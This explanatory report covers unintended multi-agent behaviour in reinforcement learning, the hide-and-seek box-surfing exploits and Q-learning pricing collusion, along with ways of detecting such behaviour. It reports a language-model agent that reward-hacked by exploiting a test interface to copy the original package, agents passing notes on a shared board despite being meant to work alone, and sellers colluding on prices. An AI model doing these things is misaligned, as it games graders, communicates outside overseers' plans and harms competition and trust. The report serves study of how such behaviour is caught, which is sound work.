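# Unintended multi-agent behaviour in reinforcement-learning experiments: how it is missed and how it is caught

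## What counts as unintended multi-agent behaviour, and how these experiments are run

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train players of board and video games, teams of warehouse robots and, more recently, language models that work on long tasks. Nobody specifies in advance how the programs should act towards one another. They sometimes cooperate where researchers assumed they would compete, or exchange messages where researchers assumed they were isolated. In this report, unintended multi-agent behaviour means interaction that differs from the assumptions in an experiment's design about who interacts, how and for what purpose.

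### How one agent learns

An agent is a trained program that acts in an environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes how, at each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action given what the agent has observed. An episode is one complete play of the task. A training run is one execution of the whole training process, and it may contain millions of episodes.

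Learning consists of changing the policy so that it earns a higher return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The reward doesn't show which action would have been right, so the agent has to try actions, including ones that look poor, and keep those that lead to more reward.

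The designer therefore controls behaviour only indirectly, through the rules and the reward, and small design choices can change it a lot. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that must return to its base. A steep slope leads straight there but destroys the rover half the time, while another route takes a few days longer and carries a smaller risk. The best policy takes the long route when the discount factor γ is 0.95, but goes down the slope when γ is 0.5 and nothing else changes.

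### What changes with a second agent

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states the environment can be in, with a rule for where an episode starts;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together.

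The reward functions determine the type of game. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. If all agents receive the same reward, they are a team. Everything in between is a general-sum game, in which the agents have some reason both to cooperate and to compete.

For example, in a small foraging task from Albrecht and colleagues, two agents start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid, with two items near the middle. Each agent has six actions: four moves, "collect" and doing nothing. Either agent can collect the first item alone, for a reward of one third. To collect the second, both agents must stand next to it and choose "collect" in the same step, and each then receives one third. An episode ends when both items are gone or after 50 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of one third is worth about 0.30 on the 13th step and about 0.20 on the 50th,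 so collecting the items sooner gives a higher return.

The best pair of policies takes 13 steps. The agent in the right corner walks straight to the heavy item and waits there, while the other picks up the light item on its way. The waiting results from the rewards and the rules rather than an explicit instruction, and here it is what a designer would hope for.

Waiting beside the heavy item is a good action only if the other agent turns up. Early in training the other agent moves more or less at random, so waiting earns almost nothing. Later, once that agent has learned to come, the same action in the same square earns a third of a point. The grid and its rules have stayed the same throughout. For two agents, the transition rule that agent 1 in effect faces is

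P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | s), summed over agent 2's actions a₂,

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, T the game's transition rule and π₂ the policy of agent 2. T is fixed, but π₂ changes with every update, so P₁ changes too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls the result non-stationary: each agent is learning a problem that the other agents' learning keeps altering.

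In the Stag Hunt, a two-player game that Albrecht and colleagues use, each player hunts either stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Against a partner that picks at random, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5, so both agents drift towards hare in the early, random phase of training. Stag becomes the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time, and each step towards hare makes that less likely. The pair can therefore settle on 2 points each even though they could get 4 each by both hunting stag. The known proofs that learning will settle down cover only restricted kinds of game, in some cases only those with two agents and two actions each. For most experiments, researchers have to train the agents and observe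 them to find out what they will do.

A second agent also makes it harder to tell whose action earned a reward. Suppose three agents all try to collect an item, two of them succeed together, and all three receive the same point. The third agent's attempt is reinforced as much as the others', even though it contributed nothing.

Agents can also influence one another through information. Some experiments include message actions, which affect only what other agents observe. But any part of the environment that one agent can change and another can observe is an interaction channel, even if nobody meant it for communication. In the doctoral dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of pursuers to catch a faster evader without any message actions. The pursuers could see only the agents' positions. By Grupen's measure, the best-coordinated teams still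 exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per time step through their positions alone.

### Unintended, unexpected and harmful

In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) formally describe how unintended behaviour arises. A designer has an overall goal for the system, F\*. Agents cannot learn from F\* directly because each sees only part of the situation, so the designer breaks it into one specification per agent (F₁, F₂ and so on), in the form of rewards and observations. Unintended behaviour arises when every agent satisfies its own specification but the group violates F\*.

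Two small grid worlds show how unintended behaviour can arise when agents are trained separately and then run together, as might happen with machines from different vendors. In both worlds, an agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching a target, and observes only its own position and its nearest target. In the first world, two agents had to gather coins. One started equally far from two coins, headed for the one nearer to its partner and arrived late, then did the same at the next coin. It trailed its partner to the end and collected nothing. This trailing occurred in 15 of 20 random coin arrangements. In the second world, two agents had to swap rooms through a single doorway. Both took the shortest path, met at the door and blocked each other until the episode ended.

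These are toy cases, and agents that cannot see each other are an easy case. The definition also assumes that the designer has a complete and correct F\*, which Altmann and colleagues concede may not be true in practice. It is safer to judge intention by the experiment's design: which agents can interact, how they can do so, and what they are rewarded for. These details are on record, so there is no need to guess what the designer had in mind.

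Unexpected behaviour is different from unintended behaviour. People use machine learning largely because they cannot specify the solution themselves, so they want it to find some solutions they did not foresee. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had improved through self-play (training against copies of itself), played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no expert would have looked for. Many viewers thought Move 37, as it is now known, was a mistake, but it started the sequence that won the game. Nobody predicted the move, but it was intended behaviour because AlphaGo was designed to win with whatever legal moves worked.

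Unintended behaviour also isn't necessarily harmful. The trailing agent in the coin world does no damage beyond wasting steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and the company trains some systems to communicate. A message that is routine in an experiment with a channel for it can be unintended in one that assumes the agents are isolated. Whether the message does harm depends on what the agents use it for.

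Unintended behaviour takes three forms, and they call for different evidence.

Agents can interact even when the experiment's designers didn't plan for it. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs left one another notes on a shared message board, although they were supposed to work alone. To establish a case like this, an investigator has to find the communication channel and show that agents used it.

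Agents that are meant to interact can do so in ways the experimenters did not plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names collusion as one of the main ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Agents collude when they cooperate in a setting, such as a market, whose purpose depends on their competing. Another example is box surfing, in which the seekers in a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders. In such cases the experimenters already know that the agents interact, so the evidence has to concern how they interact.

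Agents can also score as coordinated when the planned interaction is absent. Grupen found one such case and called it phantom coordination. Several pursuers each followed a simple chasing rule and ignored their teammates, but their paths happened to form a triangle, so they scored as if they were working together. Only a test of whether each agent responds to the others can distinguish this from real coordination.

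### Logging, environment inspection and pilot runs

Experimenters have three ordinary means of finding out whether an experiment is working as designed.

Logging is the recording of rewards, actions, messages and system events during a run. Experimenters most often watch the reward curve, a plot of average reward over training. They pause training at intervals, run the current policy for some evaluation episodes, and plot the average return. Because training depends heavily on chance, they repeat the whole run from different random starting points. Albrecht and colleagues averaged 50 training runs for the two-agent foraging task and shaded the spread between them. They also recommend putting total time steps on the horizontal axis instead of episodes, since an agent that plays longer episodes gets more practice from each one. Experimenters should be able to see from the curve whether learning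 stalls, collapses or fluctuates, and they can use it to compare methods. In the foraging task, two agents learning independently, with six actions each to explore, improved faster than a single central program choosing among all 36 pairs of actions, although both eventually reached the 13-step solution.

A return can be hard to interpret by itself, so Albrecht and colleagues advise adding other measures, such as the share of games won or the length of episodes. In the coin world of Altmann and colleagues, the agents gathered every coin whether or not one of them was trailing, but the number of steps fell by at least four on average once the researchers changed the agents' rewards or observations to prevent the trailing. Logs of individual actions and messages can reveal more, because an experimenter can search them later for answers to questions that nobody had thought of when the run began.

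In environment inspection, the experimenter checks the task, its rules and the systems around it before training. This should catch mistakes in the rules and unintended loopholes. The experimenter checks whether the reward encourages what the designer wants, and whether an agent can leave the map, pass through a wall or end an episode early to avoid a penalty. They also check what each agent can observe of the others and what it can change that the others will see. Where agents run real software, the inspection also covers the computers and networks they can reach. OpenAI, for example, tested and validated the isolated virtual machines in which its agents work.

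A pilot run is a short or small version of the experiment, used to find problems before the full run. It might use fewer agents, a smaller model or a fraction of the training time. It should expose crashes, rewards that agents never receive, unsolvable tasks and simple tricks that agents find quickly, at a fraction of the full cost. Pilots matter most when the full run is very expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

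### Language-model agents and parallel runs

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out some of that text as commands, such as running code, opening a file or searching the web, and feeds the output back to the model as its next observation. Reinforcement learning works much as it does on the grid. The agent receives a task, takes a series of actions and submits a result. A grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, turns the result into a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the kinds of action that led to high rewards more likely.

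One episode of this sort can take a long time, so developers run many in parallel. Each copy of the model works on its own task, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can do and reach. Two copies of one model running separately count as two agents because they observe different things, take different actions and receive different rewards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one set of cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents.

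In most of its training and evaluation settings OpenAI means the agents to stay isolated from one another. For some tasks it switches on tools with which a model can hand work to other agents and talk to them. In the language of stochastic games, isolation is an assumption about the transition rule. For two agents it says that the rule splits into two parts,

T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · T₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂),

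where s₁ is everything agent 1 can observe or affect, and s₂ the same for agent 2. If that holds, and each reward depends only on the agent's own part, a thousand parallel episodes are a thousand separate one-player problems. If both agents can write to and read from the same server, the rule no longer splits, and they are in a game together whether or not anyone designed it.

Parallel copies also resemble each other because they share one policy, and each update passes on behaviour that earned reward to all later copies. Two agents that use the same odd trick may have learned it from the same training, without communicating.

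Language-model agents leave a fuller record than most game-playing agents do. The transcript of an agent's run contains its actions, the outputs of its tools and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. The chain of thought often gives some indication of why the agent acted as it did.

Both are useful for spotting reward hacking, which is earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. In a well-known early example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course. In a more recent example from OpenAI, an agent tasked with recreating a software package found a previously unknown weakness in the testing interface, used it to access the original package, copied that into its submission and received a high reward. Its chain of thought included the question of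 whether this was allowed, followed by "We just need solve. Fine."

Unlike reward hacking, unintended multi-agent behaviour requires more than one agent and may bring no reward. The two agents stuck at the doorway, for example, got no reward for blocking each other. Behaviour is both when agents obtain reward through one another, for instance by sharing answers that each should have worked out alone.

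## Hide-and-seek: strategies that appeared after learning seemed finished

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena, and over hundreds of millions of games the agents replaced one strategy with another. The experiment was designed to study interaction, and the researchers followed the play closely, but they still thought the fourth strategy was the last. The agents then developed two more, the first of which used the simulated physics in a way the researchers had not known was possible.

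### The game

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square arena with randomly placed rooms and walls. The arena also held three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent could push itself in any direction, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only if they were in front of it and in its line of sight.

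A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. At every later step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the arena lost 10 points. Agents received no reward directly for using boxes or ramps or for building forts.

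All the agents shared one policy and learned by self-play, so each team's opponents improved as it did. This produced the "autocurricula" of the title, in which whenever one team finds a strategy that works, the other faces a new and harder problem that no designer had to write.

### Six phases

The agents stumbled about at first, then the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts. During the preparation phase they pushed boxes together or against a wall, locked them, and sat inside. Often each hider fetched its own box.

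After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders learned to counter this after only 10 million more. They used the preparation phase to drag both ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, and built their fort a safe distance away.

This seemed to leave the seekers with no tools, and Baker and colleagues believed it would be the final stage. They had predicted the forts, and members of the team said in interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that none of the first four strategies had surprised them. But training continued, and after about 380 million episodes the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which the team named box surfing. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told the magazine. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box and both ramps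 before building their fort, a sixth phase that the magazine dates to 458 million games.

All these counts are approximate. The magazine reports almost 390 million games for box surfing. Baker and colleagues' running count for ramp defence comes to 110 million episodes, but elsewhere they give 132.3 million.

### How box surfing worked

By this stage both ramps were locked at the edge of the arena. A locked ramp cannot move, but an agent can still climb it. A surfing seeker did the following:

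1. It grabbed an unlocked box and dragged it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbed the ramp and stepped across onto the box, which was too high to climb from the floor.
3. It grabbed the box it was standing on and pushed itself towards the hiders.
4. The box slid along underneath it as far as the fort, and the seeker jumped in.

The third step is impossible in real life. Someone who stands on a crate and pulls at it doesn't move, because their feet push the crate back as hard as their hands pull it forward. In the simulation, an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, even when it wasn't touching the ground. Grabbing an object attached the agent to it, so an agent standing on a box could grab the box and move them both across the floor.

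The researchers had written the environment themselves, yet OpenAI said the agents had found strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". The rules for moving and for carrying objects were each reasonable, but together they allowed surfing. To foresee this from the code, a reader would have had to ask what happens when an agent grabs the object it is standing on. There was little reason to ask, because an agent could get onto a box only from a ramp, and a seeker with a free ramp could use it to enter the fort. Surfing became worth learning only after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps far away, about 100 million episodes into training.

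*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine-learning results, offers a more general explanation. Designers tend to assume that a program will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they leave out some constraints that a human player might obey out of common sense or physical intuition. The agent is limited only by the rules they program.

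### Other exploits

Box surfing was one of several such discoveries. In the earliest versions, the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to run backwards away from the seekers forever while holding up a movable wall as a screen. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders who did this always won. OpenAI's team then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. A summary of OpenAI's findings on the technology site Packt Hub says that hiders learned to run off with a box only "in rare cases". Both accounts could be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but always won once they had.

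Besides locking ramps, hiders learned to remove them from the arena completely. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it slip through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it. Tech Monitor reported that seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

One surprising strategy did not rely on a flaw in the physics. It appeared in a variant of the game in which the seekers' only aim was to collect food pellets and the hiders' only aim was to stop them. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move themselves but could still be pushed, to force them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third kept its distance, then quickly fetched a box once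 the others were clear.

### What the reward could show

For following the agents' strategies, the reward curve was close to useless. Let p be the share of steps after the preparation phase in which every hider is out of sight. Leaving aside penalties for straying, a hider's average reward per step is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and a seeker's is 1 − 2p. The two always add up to zero, so the whole curve carries a single piece of information, which is how often the hiders stay hidden. Two clumsy teams can produce the same value as two expert ones. In a contest between teams, reward shows who is ahead. It does not show what either side is doing.

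A new strategy also doesn't reliably show in the reward curve. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them. Baker and colleagues attributed this to teams of one or two hiders, who often ran out of time before locking everything.

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a game of claiming tiles on a 10-by-10 grid. After 8,000 episodes, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner hid this collapse, staying near 50% throughout because the two had specialised against each other at the same pace. The result comes from one training run in a small game, but the check that exposed the collapse is easy to run, and Singh recommends regular games against a fixed outside opponent for any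 self-play training.

Such games would show that a team had become stronger or weaker, but not how. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use. A rising rating can mean that an agent has found a new strategy or that it has improved at an old one.

### Watching episodes and counting objects

Baker and colleagues recognised the strategies by watching the agents play. This works for a small arena with a handful of agents, but they expected it to become unmanageable as environments grew. They therefore also recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents had locked, during the preparation phase and over the whole game.

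These numbers followed the changes in strategy much better than reward did. The table compares the two. The ramp-defence statistic and the direction of the reward in the first four phases come from *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a follow-up study at OpenAI that used a simpler arena.

| New strategy | Hiders' reward | Change in object statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Falls | None reported |
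| Fort building | Rises | More boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | Falls | More ramp movement after preparation |
| Ramp defence | Rises | More ramp movement during preparation |
| Box surfing | Falls | Slightly more box movement after preparation |
| Surf defence | Keeps falling | More boxes locked during preparation |

Surfing, the strategy that nobody expected, produced the weakest signal, a slight rise in box movement. Seekers dragging boxes around the floor could equally cause that rise, and total distance does not show which direction a box moved. The rise might prompt a researcher to look at some episodes, but it couldn't identify surfing by itself. Researchers also have to decide what to count. In the food game, statistics on boxes and ramps would have recorded the boxes in the corner but not the hiders pushing the seekers there.

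Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. They took this as a sign that the hiders divided the work, but two agents that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. The recorded episodes are better evidence of divided work because they show hiders bringing separate boxes to the same fort.

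### Transfer tests

The third method was to test the trained agents on new tasks. Baker and colleagues built five tests from the same objects and actions. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the novelty-seeking agents and agents starting from nothing on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. In the fifth test, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from nothing and finished no better, even though the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions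 of games. The researchers attribute this to the skill being too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse it.

The researchers also tested policies saved from each of the six phases. The policies got better at returning to the start with every phase, and the last scored 20% higher than the first. Counting was best in the first phase and then got worse. On the two building tasks, the policy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones.

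The transfer tests could not have revealed the phases, let alone box surfing, because they measure what an agent can learn rather than what it does in the game. All five also put a single agent in a room, where there is no interaction to observe.

### A pilot run stopped after the fourth phase

If the team had acted on its suspicion and stopped when ramp defence appeared, the run would have ended after 110 million episodes (25 + 75 + 10). That is 29% of the episodes it took to reach box surfing and 24% of those it took to reach surf defence. With the default settings, training completed 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours. At that pace, ramp defence appears after a little over a day, box surfing after about four days and surf defence after nearly five.

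The pilot would have missed the last two strategies and therefore the flaw in the movement rule. It would also have supported the wrong conclusion that hiders are safe once they have locked the ramps away.

Waiting longer would not necessarily have revealed the next strategy. The longest wait for a new strategy up to then had been 75 million episodes. If the team had waited that long again after ramp defence, they would have stopped at 185 million episodes, and if they had doubled the length of the whole run, they would have stopped at 220 million. The next strategy appeared 270 million episodes after ramp defence.

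A smaller pilot would have missed even more of these strategies. The default setting used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play for each policy update. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence. Simplifying the arena had effects that would have been hard to predict. With one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, all six phases still appeared as long as the walls and starting positions were random. When the researchers also removed the walls, only two phases appeared.

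The team found some problems early, such as the hiders' endless running in the first versions of the arena, and fixed them before the main experiment. A short run can reveal an exploit that earns reward immediately, but box surfing earned reward only after three earlier rounds of strategy and counter-strategy.

### Whether the phases recur

Baker and colleagues based their timeline on three training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Other researchers have since reproduced the first four phases. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment on their own training system with the same arena, policy design and settings. They reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI had, and also reached it in an arena twice the size, though this took almost twice as long on the same hardware. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement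 Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the simpler arena, which has a single fixed room in one corner. They obtained all four phases of that version with half the experience ordinary self-play needed, by starting many games from situations where the agents still had a lot to learn.

These successes don't show how often an ordinary run falls short. Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original experiment, measured this directly with Edwards. They enlarged the simpler arena from 6 to 9 metres, doubled the length of the games, and trained with at least eight seeds per method. When they placed the boxes and the ramp at random, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60% of runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in only 25%. At that rate, a set of three runs would include no ramp defence about 42% of the time.

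Kanitscheider and Edwards then added a "teacher", a second learning program that chose where the boxes and the ramp started. In the two best versions, the teacher earned reward for arrangements in which the agents' predictions of their own reward were wrong or inconsistent. Ramp use then appeared in every run, and ramp defence in 89% to 100% of them. The difference probably arises because an agent has to stumble on a new use for an object before it can learn it, which happens less often in a larger space. Two runs with identical code can end with different strategies, so a behaviour's absence from one run is weak evidence that the environment doesn't allow it.

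All three of these follow-up studies measured progress up to ramp defence, so how reliably box surfing recurs is still an open question.

Similar strategies have since appeared after far fewer games. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the research group MirroS, describes a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model. The model acts by writing short programs, and after every round of five games it writes down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth (at most 50 games). In 2019 the same steps took about 25 million and 100 million games. The report warns against using these figures to compare efficiency, because the 2019 agents started from nothing and the pretrained model already had general knowledge of tools and space.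 Its training text may well have included descriptions of the original experiment.

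## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In hide-and-seek, researchers could recognise a new strategy by watching the agents play. In a simulated market, each agent only sets a price, so researchers have only a list of prices and profits to study. High prices may mean that the sellers are cooperating to keep them high, or that they have failed to learn how to compete.

Economists care about the difference because firms increasingly let software set their prices, while competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Sellers that kept prices high without exchanging a message could escape the law. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential experiment in which each of two learning programs was rewarded only for its own profit. Neither program was told to cooperate, yet both learned to charge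 well above the competitive price. The economists were looking for collusion, so the result did not surprise them, but it would be unintended behaviour in a real market, where sellers are supposed to compete.

### The market

In each period, two sellers choose their prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply. With the values that Calvano and colleagues chose for their main setting, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

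q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 4 sets how readily customers respond to price, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as large as possible. A critique of the experiment by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, includes the profits that follow from the formula:

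| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (1.47) | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both monopoly (1.93) | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| Seller 1 competitive, seller 2 monopoly | 0.3679 | 0.1180 |

Both sellers earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but either could earn even more for one period by undercutting the other. The sellers chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

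### How the sellers learned

Each seller used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Here the action was a price, and the situation was the pair of prices the sellers had charged in the previous period, the only history they stored. With 15 prices to choose from, each seller's table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

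After every period, the agent updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the seller chose, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term uses the highest entry for any price a′ available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95. If an entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best entry in the new situation is 6.00, then with α at 0.15 the new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 5.15.

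A seller that always picked the price with the highest entry would never learn about the others. In period t, each seller therefore picked a price at random with probability exp(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β was 0.000004, so about two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

The sellers could not send messages or see each other's tables. Their only interaction channel was the prices themselves.

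Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They ended a session once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

### The profit-gain index

To measure how far the sellers had moved from competition, Calvano and colleagues calculated

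Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means competitive profit and an index of 1 means monopoly profit. In the main setting the index averaged 0.85. Given the profits in the table above, each seller earned an average of about 0.32 per period (0.2229 + 0.85 × 0.1146), 44% more than it would have earned by competing. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

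The result held under many changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and 0.70 when sellers could choose from 100 prices. It was below 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had sellers set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. These sellers also learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they increasingly settled into price cycles, though prices stayed above the competitive level.

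The two sellers settled on the same price, as a textbook cartel would, in only 28% of the main sessions. In another 37% they settled on two different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually between two values. A monitor that searched for identical prices would have missed most of these sessions.

### High prices without coordination

A high index can also come from sellers that have learned nothing. According to den Boer and colleagues, two sellers that pick from the menu at random earn 0.2799 each on average. Their index is

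(0.2799 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.50.

Random sellers score this well because nearly all the prices on the menu are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the menu on the competitive price, random sellers earned about 0.172, an index of −0.44. The index therefore depends partly on which prices the experimenter lets sellers choose from.

Sellers can also finish learning and still choose the wrong strategy. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak trained Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce, and the firms held back output, which raised prices. But firms with no memory and no concern for the future held back even more. Those firms cannot have been colluding in any useful sense, because they could not remember a rival's defection or take its future consequences into account.

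Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to the competitive price. Its profit that period rises from 0.3375 to 0.3679, a gain of 0.0304. If the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn the competitive profit for just one period, the first seller loses 0.1146 relative to the monopoly profit, or 0.109 after discounting. A seller that has learned to expect this response does best to keep its price high, whereas a seller whose rival would not respond would earn more by cutting.

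Calvano and colleagues first ran the experiment in conditions where punishment could not work. Sellers without memory had an index only slightly above the 0.12 that results from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the menu. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the index fell to 0.16. If poor learning had caused the high prices in the main setting, it should have caused them in these conditions too.

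### Forcing one seller to cut its price

In a more direct test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one seller to charge a lower price for a single period, then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again. The table shows a typical case, in which both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. The average replies come from a 2019 draft of the paper, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

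| Period | Cutting seller's price | Rival's price | Cutting seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| 2 | about 1.56 | about 1.55 | about 0.25 |
| 3 onwards | rises towards 1.78 | rises towards 1.78 | rises towards 0.32 |

In period 1 the cut is profitable, because the rival sets its price at the same time and cannot yet respond. In period 2 the rival drops its price by 13%. The seller that made the cut, now free to choose, could return straight to 1.78 but cuts its price further. Its table evidently contains low estimates for charging a high price just after a cut. Both sellers then raise their prices gradually, and in most sessions they return to their original prices after five to seven periods.

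The forced price cut reduced the cutting seller's discounted profit by about 3% over the whole sequence. The cut was unprofitable in 97% of the sessions that had settled on a price of 1.78, and in more than 95% of all sessions when the researchers chose the cut with the highest short-run profit.

The rival seller cut its price by almost the same amount whether the cut that researchers forced on the other seller was small or large. When they forced one seller down from 1.78 to only 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. This counts against a purely mechanical explanation, because if the sellers simply drifted back to their usual prices after any disturbance, a small cut should have produced a small dip.

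The researchers could also look up what each seller would do after any pair of prices, including pairs that never occurred in normal play. In 92% of sessions, the sellers would return to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points. Nobody had as complete a description of the hide-and-seek agents, whose strategies were spread across the weights of a neural network.

### Whether the response is really punishment

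Den Boer and colleagues argue that a price war followed by a recovery does not prove collusion. To show this, they allowed only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, so that they could list every possible strategy.

Their counterexample uses two sellers, A and B. Both charge the low price in the period after A undercuts B, and the high price at all other times. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, which leaves A worse off and looks just like punishment. But if B undercuts A, A does not respond. B could undercut in every period and earn 0.3679 each time instead of 0.3375, so the high price lasts only because B has not learned to do so.

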